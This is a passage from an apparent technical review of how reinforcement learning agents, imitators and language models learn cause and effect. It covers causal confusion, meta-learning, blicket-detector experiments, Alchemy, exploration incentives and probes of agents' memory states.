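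*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinction. If nothing hidden influences both the agent's choice of action and the outcome, then P(outcome | action) equals P(outcome | do(action)), and ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the right quantity. That estimate covers the effects of the agent's own actions in the situations it visits, but not the relations among other things in the room. The survey also notes that narrow exploration can reinforce misleading correlations. For example, an agent that always takes the same route never learns which landmarks along it matter.

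A further obstacle is that an agent in an ordinary environment can't directly set the state of an object such as a lamp. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, points out that an agent's actions are movements of its own body. It has to learn which sequence of movements amounts to an intervention on something else.

### Imitators that copy the wrong thing

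Learning cause and effect is harder for agents that learn from demonstrations, because they make no interventions during training. For example, a network might learn to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images. If the images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network then drives the car itself, it doesn't start braking, because it brakes only when the light is on and the light comes on only when it brakes.

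This example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They define causal confusion, or causal misidentification, as what happens when a policy trained to imitate an expert fails because it relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. The telltale sign is that a network does worse when given more information.

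They tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the "confounded" version, the input included the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. In the original version, that number was missing or random. Networks with identical designs were trained on the same demonstrations, and all predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. When the networks took control, those that had been given the expert's previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the confounded network played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

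De Haan and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network in the study received the car's recent path as an extra input.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, with a spread of 5.7 for the first network and 2.6 for the second, so the difference in distance is the more reliable result. This finding is awkward for research on memory, because an agent needs a record of the past under partial observability, but that record also contains the agent's past actions, which are easy to copy.

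De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on trial and error. They train a single network to imitate the expert with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act on any guess about which inputs matter. With 30 inputs, there are about a billion guesses. The network then plays episodes with different subsets, and a simple regression on the total rewards estimates how much each input helps or harms. On the two control tasks, a few tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes and remove most of the gap. In Pong and one other game, the method matched a network that had never seen the misleading number.

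The method needs inputs that each describe one thing. When the researchers scrambled the inputs of one control task so that every number mixed several quantities, the score after practice fell from −137 to −145, and the score after expert corrections fell from −140 to −165. For the games, they first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 separate numbers.

Reinforcement learning agents have some protection against the brake-light error because they are in control during training, so a policy that waited for the light before braking would crash and lose reward. Training doesn't protect them from the lamp error in the same way, because following the lamp works for as long as the timer controls it.

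Later work found many variants of causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies imitators that repeat their previous action. It removes the problem by targeting that one misleading input, without practice in the environment. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, find misleading inputs by changing the starting state of an episode.

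The problem remains unsolved. Current robot models, for example, can tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each variant of the problem has so far needed its own remedy or repeated corrections from an expert, and nobody has shown that a remedy designed for one variant works on another. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some attribute the failures to covariate shift, in which an imitator's small errors lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated, rather than to misleading inputs. The two explanations are compatible, since a misleading input does harm only once the situations change.

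### Learning how to find causes

The causal structure in the lamp room is the same in every episode, so an agent can store a fixed response in its weights. If the structure changes every episode, no fixed response works, so the agent has to work out the new structure during the episode and keep the result in its memory state.

In meta-reinforcement learning, an outer loop of ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights of a recurrent network over many related tasks. The network also receives its last action and reward as inputs, so it can carry what it has learned about the current task from step to step. This inner loop continues to work after training ends and the weights stop changing.

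Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, used this method to test whether causal reasoning could arise from reward alone. Their agent was an LSTM with 192 units. Each episode had the following steps:

1. The environment drew a new causal graph over five variables. Ten arrows were possible, each with a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. One variable without causes was always hidden.
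2. For four steps, the agent selected one of the four visible variables and saw the resulting values.
3. In a final quiz, the environment set one visible variable to −5 and told the agent which. The agent chose a variable and received its value as the reward.

The researchers held out 408 graphs for testing, including every relabelled version of each held-out structure. Choosing at random earns −1.25 on average. An agent that only avoids the variable set to −5 earns about 0, and an agent without memory scored 0.08. To do better, an agent has to pick a variable that rises when another is set to −5.

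Correlations alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose B has a single cause, A, with a weight of −1, and A has no causes. In the very rare cases where B happens to be −5, A averages +2.5. In the quiz, however, the environment sets B to −5 directly, which doesn't affect A, so A stays close to 0. A player who relied on the correlation would expect A to be high and pick it.

The agents trained under different data conditions. Observational agents saw ordinary samples from the graph. "Conditional" agents also had only observational data, but they could select a variable and see a sample in which it happened to be 5. Interventional agents set the selected variable to 5. Counterfactual agents did the same, but their quiz reused the random noise from the previous step, so inferring that noise could help them.

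| Comparison | Overall p-value | Where the advantage appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional agent over the best possible associative player | 0.00006 | When the variable set in the quiz had a cause |
| Interventional agent over conditional agent | 0.06 | When the hidden variable confounded the one set in the quiz (p = 0.00001) |
| Counterfactual agent over interventional agent | 0.00002 | When several variables tied for the highest expected value |

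Each advantage appeared where the theory of causation predicts one, which is better evidence than the overall scores. The agents also did better when they chose which variables to examine than when the variables were chosen at random. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the agents learned causal reasoning, including counterfactual reasoning, without a built-in notion of causation.

Some of these results could have simpler explanations. In these tasks, arrows could run only from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, and the variables always appeared in the same positions. Over millions of episodes, an agent could learn that a variable never affects those before it. That rule alone would stop the agent from choosing a cause in the quiz, and the associative player did not have the rule.

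The interventional quiz also has a shortcut. An agent that sets each visible variable to 5 once has already seen the answer with the sign reversed, so it only has to remember which variable fell the most when it set the quiz variable. An agent that picks variables at random never tries the quiz variable in 32% of episodes (0.75⁴), so trying each variable once would explain much of the benefit of letting the agent choose. In a version with curved relationships, where reversing the sign would often give the wrong answer, the interventional agent still earned far more reward than the best agent with only observational data. Agents trained this way are therefore not limited to that one rule, but the experiment does not show how general their method was.

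The scale was also small. Each episode lasted five steps, and the largest graphs had six variables. The environment gave the agent an action for setting each variable, whereas the blicket and Alchemy experiments require agents to discover a rule about objects.

Lansdell removed the ready-made interventions. In an "escape room" on a 5 by 5 grid, one of three buttons opens a door, and the correct button changes every episode. For 20 steps, the agent watches a white box bounce around and sometimes open the door. The agent then has 10 steps to move a different box, which is too few to try every button. After about 200,000 episodes, the agent chose the correct button most of the time.

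The white box turned red at the correct button, so the agent could succeed by remembering where that happened, much as it would remember a cue in a T-maze. Training had also rewarded the agent for using what it saw. It was not copying the white box's movements, since the two boxes moved in different ways. The task shows that an agent can learn from reward to apply what it watched to its own actions, without needing a general idea of causation.

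### What an agent can learn from watching experiments

Imitation sometimes produces causal confusion, but whether it does depends heavily on what the demonstrations contain. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) whether an agent could learn to do science by reading about other people's experiments.

Their argument depends on the difference between a strategy for experimenting and the facts it uncovers. Suppose an expert always starts by changing each variable in turn, then uses the results to pursue a goal. An agent can easily imitate the experimental phase because it is a fixed sequence. Once the agent has carried it out on a new system, it has all the information it needs to choose well. In principle, it could also have learned from demonstrations how to use that information.

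To test this, the researchers trained a transformer agent to imitate an optimal expert on graphs of five variables, A to E. In training, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the test, the agent had to make E as large as possible, and D had the strongest influence on E. The agent therefore had to discover a kind of causal link it had never seen.

The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four simpler rules. One rule was to repeat the experiment that had given the highest value of the target variable. Another was to repeat the experiment that had changed the target most, with its sign reversed if necessary, much like the shortcut in the 2019 quiz. The other two used only correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's much better than they matched any of the four rules.

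A second experiment had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, even for sets of variables it had never seen together.

These imitators avoided causal confusion, probably because the graph changed every episode. No fixed cue could predict the expert's final choice, so the network had to use the results of the experiments. In the experimental phase, copying the pattern of previous actions was correct, because the expert did choose each action by that pattern.

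Passive training still had limits. The agent had to intervene during the test. The demonstrations had to contain good experiments, and the agent never ran out of new demonstrations. In a harder task with images, the agent had to find the odd one out among several objects. When the researchers added explanations in words, agents could learn the right rule even from data in which the possible rules always gave the same answer, because the explanations supplied information that the demonstrations lacked.

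### What a sufficiently capable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The proof concerns an agent that makes one decision to maximise a known utility U. The changes are interventions that set or shift any variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent learns which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. If its regret is at most δ after every change, then its choices determine an approximate causal model P′ with

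$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

Here v_i is the value of a variable, pa_i the values of its direct causes, and γ an error that is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem's two main assumptions are that the agent's decision does not change any part of the environment that affects its utility, and that no single policy is best in every environment. It also excludes some finely balanced environments in which a causal link makes no difference to expected utility.

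The lamp room illustrates the proof. An experimenter lights the lamp by hand in every episode. With probability q she leaves the door alone, and otherwise she opens it herself. The agent knows q but cannot see the door. If p is the chance that the door is open when she leaves it alone, walking to the door earns on average

$$q(3p - 2) + (1 - q)$$

When q is small, the agent should walk, because she has probably opened the door. As q rises, the average reward for walking falls, and with p = 0.5 it reaches zero at q = 2/3, so a perfect agent switches from walking to staying there. Anyone who knows the rewards can calculate p = 0.5 from the switching point. Repeating the test with the lamp put out by hand gives 0.5 again, so the lamp has no effect on the door.

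An agent that treated the lamp as the cause would walk at every value of q and lose up to 0.5 points per episode. An agent that never lost more than 0.1 points could switch at any q between 0.60 and 0.73, so estimates of p would range from 0.44 to 0.55. The full proof applies the same method to one variable after another, working back from the utility to its causes.

This theorem does not cover most reinforcement learning tasks, because an agent's actions usually change its environment. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks. Judging by its title, the later paper *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses this case.

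Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that do change their environment. It concerns new goals rather than new environments. The agent sees the full state, the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and its rules never change. For every goal made of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of every transition to within

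$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 201 steps must encode a transition probability of 0.3 to within 0.05.

This proof also uses the point at which the agent switches buttons. Suppose an action produces an outcome 30% of the time. The agent succeeds if it presses one button and then gets the outcome at most k times in ten tries, or if it presses another button and gets it more than k times. The chance of getting the outcome at most twice is 38%, and the chance of getting it at most three times is 65%. A competent agent therefore starts pressing the first button when k reaches 3, which gives an estimate of 3 in 10.

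The researchers tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that completely failed at some goals. They also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not have learned a model of these probabilities.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to achieve new goals than to succeed in new environments. If two things, like the lamp and the door, always change in the same step, an agent can predict the results of all its actions without knowing which causes the other, or whether something else causes both. This knowledge becomes important only when somebody changes one of them separately.

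The theorems are compatible with the failures in Animal-AI and other tests because their conclusions hold for robust agents, and the agents that failed were not robust. The 2024 theorem also implies that an agent without a causal model must do badly after some change, as the lamp-follower does when somebody rewires the lamp. Richens and Everitt note that training for reward need not produce a causal model, and cannot produce one if the training data are compatible with several such models.

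The hidden-food tests also fall outside both theorems, because the agent's movements affect its reward and it cannot see the full state. Even where the theorems apply, they describe what information the policy contains, not how the network stores or uses it. For example, an enormous table listing the best action after every possible change would satisfy the 2024 theorem.

### What an explicit causal model adds

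Causal reinforcement learning gives the agent, or its designer, a causal model rather than relying on one to emerge. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the environment as a set of mechanisms and hidden sources of variation. The agent has a causal diagram, which is a simplified map of which variables influence which. The diagram may also include hidden common causes.

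The clearest benefit comes when an agent learns from records of people's decisions. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe doctors who give aggressive treatment mainly to patients who seem severely ill. Suppose half of all patients have a severe form of a disease, and doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in severe cases | 50% | 30% |
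| Recovery in mild cases | 95% | 90% |
| Recovery in the records | 54.5% | 84% |
| Recovery if every patient had the same care | 72.5% | 60% |

The treatment helps both groups, yet the records make it look harmful, because the treated patients were sicker. An agent that learned from the records alone would stop using it. If the records include severity, z, a causal diagram justifies a correction called back-door adjustment:

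$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{treatment})) = \sum_z P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{treatment}, z)\,P(z)$$

This calculation weights each group by its share of all patients instead of its share of treated patients, and gives the figures in the last row. If nobody recorded severity, more records of the same kind would not help, and the designer could see this from the diagram. An agent that treated patients by trial and error could find the right figures, but only by withholding a useful treatment from some patients.

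Bareinboim and colleagues also use causal diagrams to decide which variables an agent should intervene on, to combine old records with new experiments, and to determine when imitation can match an expert's performance. In another application, the agent considers its own first impulse. If a hidden cause influences both that impulse and the outcome, the impulse is evidence about the hidden cause, and the agent may do better to act against the impulse.

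The survey reports large gains from such methods. Its version of PPO removed at least 99.8% of the performance gap that misleading features caused, and its method for learning from confounded records earned 65% more reward. These results come from test environments that the researchers built to contain those problems. They also built their version of PPO to ignore misleading features, so its score measures how much excluding those features helps, not whether an agent could discover them by itself.

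Most of these methods start with a list of variables and at least part of the diagram. An agent in Animal-AI starts with pixels, and Lansdell notes that explicit causal models are hard to scale to such inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that a network trained end to end can find its own representation of causes and answer new questions quickly, because it has done most of the computation during training. But the designer then has no diagram to inspect, and has to infer from the agent's behaviour or internal state what it has learned.

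## Experiments in which agents must discover a hidden causal rule

Learners show most clearly that they can find causes when they have to discover a new rule by experiment. Psychologists test this in children with a blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when the right objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Blickets can't be identified by their appearance, so the learner has to try objects out.

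The rule can be disjunctive, meaning any one blicket switches the machine on, or conjunctive, meaning it takes at least two. An overhypothesis is a belief about which kinds of rule are possible, as opposed to which objects are blickets.

### Eleven possible machines

Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, count eleven possible machines for three objects, seven disjunctive and four conjunctive. If A and B are blickets, C is not, and the machine needs both blickets to turn on, four tests are enough to work this out.

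| Test | Result | Machines still possible | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Off | 7 | Disjunctive machines on which A is a blicket |
| B alone | Off | 5 | Disjunctive machines on which B is a blicket |
| A and B | On | 2 | C as the only blicket, and conjunctive machines without both A and B |
| A and C | Off | 1 | The conjunctive machine on which all three are blickets |

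The third test shows that the rule is conjunctive, because A and B switch the machine on together but neither does alone. On a disjunctive machine with the same blickets, A alone would have switched it on, and that result would have been enough to identify the rule.

Some tests are much more informative than others. The next table assumes that all eleven machines are equally likely before the first test.

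| First test | Chance that the machine lights up | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 36% | 0.95 bits |
| Two objects | 73% | 0.85 bits |
| All three objects | 100% | 0 bits |

One column rises as the other falls. An agent rewarded for lighting the machine should always put every object on it. This lights all eleven machines, so the agent learns nothing about which one it has. Kosoy and colleagues make the same point about rewarding an agent for switching the machine on.

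A learner can fail by running poor tests like this one, by drawing the wrong conclusion from good tests, or by reaching the right conclusion and failing to act on it. Any of these faults can produce a low score, so the most useful experiments perform one of the steps for the learner and check whether the score recovers.

### How children explore

Kosoy and colleagues tested 85 children aged four and five on a virtual version of the machine. The children first watched a video of two other machines, which clearly showed about half of them that one machine was conjunctive and the other disjunctive but was ambiguous for the rest. All the children then explored a third machine with new objects and said which ones were blickets.

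The children took 12 to 24 seconds on average to light the machine, depending on the condition, but played for about three minutes in total. Their continued play was partly prompted, because after the first success the experimenter asked whether they wanted to try something else.

Kosoy and colleagues found that 71% of the children who had seen both rules ran enough tests for a perfect reasoner to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the other children. These figures measure only the quality of the tests. The children themselves were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, but they made many mistakes.

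An ideal player needs about 3.5 tests on average. Children who had seen both rules tried more than five different combinations and repeated some of them. About two thirds of all the children also put the same objects on the machine in a different order, and some tested the empty machine. They may have been checking whether order or chance mattered. If so, their testing was inefficient only under the assumption that the machine was one of the eleven the researchers considered.

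### Trained agents on familiar and new machines

The study of children did not test any trained agents, but in a companion paper, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, on a version of the task without images. In this version, a single action tests any combination of objects, and the agent decides when to stop testing and take a quiz. The quiz covers each object in turn and gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the reward depends on knowing which objects are blickets rather than on lighting the machine.

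When training included every machine, agents with an LSTM clearly outperformed agents without memory. No agents did well on machines held out of training. In a version that rewarded agents for naming the rule, they quickly learned to tell conjunctive machines from disjunctive ones, even held-out ones, but still could not tell which objects were blickets.

This failure may reflect the training more than the algorithms. In the broadest held-out test, the agents trained on only four of six machines, few enough to memorise. Dasgupta and colleagues' agents, which trained on tens of thousands of causal graphs, succeeded on new ones. Other held-out tests excluded one of the two rules from training, and even an ideal learner that had seen only disjunctive machines would have reason to expect another disjunctive machine.

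Kosoy and colleagues made agents run a fixed number of tests before the quiz to see whether too little testing was the problem. PPO and A2C did worse under this requirement. More tests do not help an agent that can't interpret them, although the longer wait for a reward may also have made learning harder.

The result was different for a decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded episodes which actions lead to a chosen level of reward. It scored 0.16 out of 3 when trained on records of random play, but 2.37 when the random player in those records had to keep testing for 15 steps before its quiz. Training on records from a trained PPO agent gave a score of only 0.26. The decision transformer could evidently learn from records of good experiments, so its low scores were due to the poor experiments in the other records.

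### Language models and the conjunctive rule

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, found that language models that choose their own tests reliably infer disjunctive rules but struggle with conjunctive ones, as human adults often do. Preschool children infer conjunctive rules more readily than adults when given suitable evidence.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap using a machine and four objects, two of which were blickets. An answer counted only if both the rule and the exact set of blickets were right, so a random guess would succeed about once in 32 tries.

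| Player | Disjunctive | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues also compare the models with six "top" humans per rule, but they picked those people because they had answered correctly, so no model could have beaten them. Each model's percentage comes from 24 trials (six arrangements, each repeated four times), so small differences mean little. Even successful players need more tests to solve conjunctive machines, so a lower score on them is not by itself evidence of a bias.

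In the same study, each person in a second group watched an active player's tests and their results. On conjunctive machines, 45% of these observers identified the exact set of blickets, compared with 69% of the active players. Both groups had the same evidence, so the observers must have drawn worse inferences from it. Samiei and colleagues suggest that people learn more from tests that address the hypotheses they already have in mind. Giving GPT-5's tests to the weaker models would similarly show whether those models fail because of their tests or their inferences.

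In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved every standard machine, though the instructions had told it that the rule was either conjunctive or disjunctive. The researchers therefore made the rule change without warning. At first A and B together lit the machine, but after a few successes it needed C, D and E together.

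They ran 50 episodes with the model alone and 50 with a written plan that led it through testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing the evidence and verifying the answer. In another 50 episodes, a second model also watched for signs of a rule change and alerted the first.

| Version | Answered before seeing any result of the new rule | Correct after seeing such results | Correct overall |
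|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 14% | 73.3% | 70% |
| With plan | 28% | 93.9% | 68% |
| With plan and monitor | 6% | 95.3% | 90% |

Episodes that ended before the rule changed counted as correct in the overall figure. The plan made the model test more thoroughly, so the model triggered the change more often, but it then tended to answer immediately with the old rule. The monitor mostly prevented this.

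In episodes where the model on its own had seen the new rule, it gave eight wrong answers, all of which named all five objects. Placing all five on such a machine does light it, so the model had apparently noticed the change but had not removed objects to find out which ones mattered. This suggests that it experimented poorly, and its improvement with the plan supports that reading. However, the plan also told the model to review its evidence, so better experiments may not be the only reason it improved.

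Some of the discovery came from the monitor, which its designers had prepared to look for a changed rule. The researchers work for Amigo AI, the company behind the design, and chose their main measure of accuracy after an early run. The plan and monitor gave no reliable benefit on two other unusual machines. When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, all three versions scored between 73% and 77%. When the order of the objects mattered, the model solved 20% of episodes alone and 30% with both aids.

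### Alchemy and its hidden chemistry

In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built a much richer test for reinforcement learning agents. The agent dips stones into coloured potions that change the stones' size, colour or shape, then drops them into a cauldron for points. A stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points, depending on its appearance.

A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and which stones are valuable. It stays the same for the ten trials of an episode and changes in the next episode. All 167,424 possible chemistries follow certain principles. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so an agent that sees red make a stone larger can infer that green would make it smaller. An agent that has learned these principles needs only a few tests to work out a new chemistry.

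Wang and colleagues compared two trained agents with three hand-coded players. The trained agents were IMPALA with an LSTM and V-MPO with a gated transformer, each trained for 20 billion steps. Among the hand-coded players, the ideal observer tracks which chemistries are still possible and plans accordingly, while the oracle is given the chemistry from the start. The random player has no memory and dips a stone into random potions until the stone is worth 15 points.

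| Player | Score per episode |
|---|---|
| IMPALA, 3D version | 140.2 |
| Random player | 145.7 |
| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| V-MPO, 3D version | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle | 288.5 |

The ideal observer scored only four points lower than the oracle, so having to discover the chemistry reduces the score very little. V-MPO beat random dipping by less than a tenth of the ideal observer's margin. Poor vision or clumsy movement cannot be the main reason for V-MPO's low score, because it did no better in the symbolic version, which describes the stones and potions directly and requires no movement.

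Poor experiments cannot be the main reason either. An analysis of V-MPO's actions showed that a perfect reasoner could effectively have worked out the chemistry from them. Yet V-MPO used as many potions in the last trial as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer. A model that ignores the opposite effects of paired potions also fitted V-MPO's choices better than one that uses them. This is the clearest case of an agent that collects good evidence, even if only by accident, and fails to infer the rule from it.

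Wang and colleagues then gave V-MPO the true chemistry as an extra input in the symbolic version, and it scored almost as well as the ideal observer. It also improved greatly when it received only the list of chemistries consistent with its observations so far, which is the ideal observer's belief state. V-MPO could therefore act well in this version when it was given the inference it had failed to make.

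In the 3D version, the same information helped much less until the agent also received the symbolic description of the stones and potions. Although the agent had the right answer, it apparently could not connect the information about, say, red potions with the red potion in its image. Long sequences of movement were not the obstacle, since the agent needed the same movements when it had the description.

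Another change to the training showed that V-MPO's network could make the inference. Besides training it to earn reward, the researchers trained it to count the visible stones and potions of each kind and to name the chemistry. In the symbolic version, it then came close to the ideal observer without any extra information during the test. The counting tasks helped more than naming the chemistry. As with MERLIN, the network learned something from an additional training signal that it had not learned from reward alone.

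*A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates prediction from planning. It trains a transformer to predict what happens in the symbolic version, then uses the transformer to search through possible sequences of actions. The resulting agent did better than earlier agents that learned without such a model.

### Testing to learn and testing to earn

Children and reinforcement learning agents may also explore for different reasons. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, contrast causal learning, whose goal is an accurate picture of the world, with classical reinforcement learning, where learning about the world is only a means to increase reward. Human goals change often, as Lange and Kording (2025) point out in *Causality in the human niche*, so knowledge with no immediate use can become useful later, whereas an agent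 with one fixed goal benefits less from it.

One remedy is to reward an agent for novelty or information. The well-known risk is the "noisy TV" problem, in which the agent keeps watching random static because it is always new. Yiu and colleagues favour empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions A determine the outcomes O:

$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

H(O) measures the variety of outcomes in bits, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If an agent tries all settings equally often, a light switch scores 1 bit and a dimmer with eight reliable levels scores 3 bits. A dial scores 0 if it sets the brightness at random, however much the brightness varies.

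To test whether people value having both variety and control, Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that made stars. The first always made stars of the same size, the second made random sizes, and the third made a size that matched the slot the player used. 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the third machine when asked which they would keep for making new things. 59% of the adults also chose it when asked which they would keep to play with, but the children split almost evenly among the three.

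The children therefore valued control when they had something to make, but the study found little evidence that they seek it in free play. It also tested no artificial agents, so it cannot show that a different motive would make an agent learn causes.

An agent rewarded for empowerment could gain full control of a blicket detector's light without learning which objects are blickets. The light is either on or off, so empowerment cannot exceed 1 bit, and the agent reaches that maximum by alternating between placing every object on the detector and placing none. A reward for information about the rule would instead favour testing objects one at a time.

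Poor incentives also explain only part of the failures. The blicket quiz rewarded agents for knowing the answer, but they still failed on new machines. In Alchemy, V-MPO did not use the evidence it needed even though it had it. Better incentives to explore can improve an agent's experiments, but they do not teach it to interpret the results.

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent directly for visiting situations where it is unsure what causes what. The agent estimates the probability that each variable influences each of the others, and its reward is the total uncertainty of these estimates. A probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit, while 0.99 adds only 0.08. In principle this avoids the noisy TV problem, because the static stops being rewarding once the agent is confident that nothing influences it.

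The agent can also hold different causal graphs for different circumstances. For example, pushing a door opens it only when it is unlocked. The agent tests a suspected cause by setting that variable and checking whether this improves its prediction of the suspected effect.

In one simulated environment, this agent predicted 63% of outcomes correctly in situations unlike those in training, compared with 48% without the checks. In a second environment, the checks made almost no difference (52% and 50%). On later tasks there, the full agent earned 13.8 points per episode, compared with 11.2 for the method it builds on, though both scores varied widely between runs. Testing by intervention seems to help in some causal structures. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the curiosity reward, because Zhao and colleagues kept it when they removed the checks.

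*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the value of intervening from the value of having more data. The system learns causal graphs from images of scenes such as rows of dominoes. Watching may not reveal the direction of causation, since a chain running from left to right can produce the same correlations as one running from right to left. Intervening on one domino can reveal the direction, because only the dominoes further along the chain respond.

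In a controlled domino task, 1,800 interventions were enough to recover the whole causal graph in each of three runs. Using 1,800 or even 3,600 extra observations instead left the direction of six arrows undetermined. Choosing the interventions cleverly worked no better than cycling through the variables in a fixed order. With only a few variables to test, whether a learner intervenes apparently matters much more than which variable it picks.

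The system did less well on some other scenes, making nine errors in the graph for a hanging spring. Ding and colleagues also gave it help that a child with a blicket detector does not get, telling it which variables to look for and providing labelled examples of their values. It also chose its experiments using a hand-written rule rather than reward.

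## What the agents' internal states contain

Wang and colleagues identified V-MPO's weakness in Alchemy by giving the agent the answer as an extra input. Researchers can also examine an agent's memory state directly, and change it to see how the agent's behavior changes.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

Experiments on memory states can support three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the three-wall scene |
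|---|---|---|
| The fact is readable | A linear probe predicts it in new episodes, and does better than a control probe | The probe picks the right wall far more than a third of the time |
| The agent uses the fact | Changing that part of the state alters behaviour as predicted, and a random change of the same size does not | Changing "middle" to "left" sends the agent up the left ramp |
| The agent uses it as the ability requires | The behaviour carries over to layouts the agent never practised | The agent finds the reward from a new starting point, or after someone moves it in full view |

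A probe could read a hidden ball from V-JEPA 2's encoder, but the model's predictor mostly left the ball out. This is an example of the first claim holding without the second.

A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to memory. If the agent has turned to face the middle wall, the current image already gives the answer, so researchers should train a second probe on the image alone. Even a network with random weights preserves much of its recent input, so training the same probe on an untrained network is another useful control. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) adds a third control, which pairs each internal state with the belief from a different moment. A high score on these shuffled pairs would have to come from something other than the match between state and belief.

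Probe accuracy also depends on when the agent's internal state is read. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe for whether an agent in a grid world held a key was 100% accurate before the agent reasoned about its next move, but only 89.5% accurate afterwards. Accuracy for the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

*CORA* (2026) tested reinforcement learning agents that had to remember whether their target was a ball or a key. A probe on the final memory state identified the target 98.8% of the time with the paper's own memory design and 80.2% of the time with Mamba, a selective state-space model. But an episode ends when the agent goes to one of two objects, so the final state may reflect the object in front of the agent or the choice it has just made. Probing the state halfway down the corridor would give better evidence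 of memory.

### Agents that play hiding games

Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, trained agents on a game called cache. One agent hides an object in a simulated home and wins only if another agent fails to find it. The hider explores the room, chooses a general area, then picks an exact spot, such as inside a drawer or behind a television.

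The probes' findings reflect extra training and built-in components as well as reward. Reward trained the agents' decisions but was too noisy a signal to train their vision, so the researchers also trained the visual network to predict the next image from the current image and action, and to infer which action had come between two images. They gave the agents a built-in map of what they had seen at each position, and a module that simulated a seeker searching the room.

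After training, Weihs and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the agent's recurrent state and tested them on new rooms and objects.

- **Containment.** The hider moved an object either into a container or behind it. The classifier told the two apart 71.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the next best model.
- **Permanence.** An object moved along a path until it was completely out of sight. The classifier inferred its location 64% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the next best model.
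- **Free space.** The agent turned by 90 degrees, and the classifier had to say whether the previous view had more open floor. It was right 84.9% of the time, better than every comparison model.

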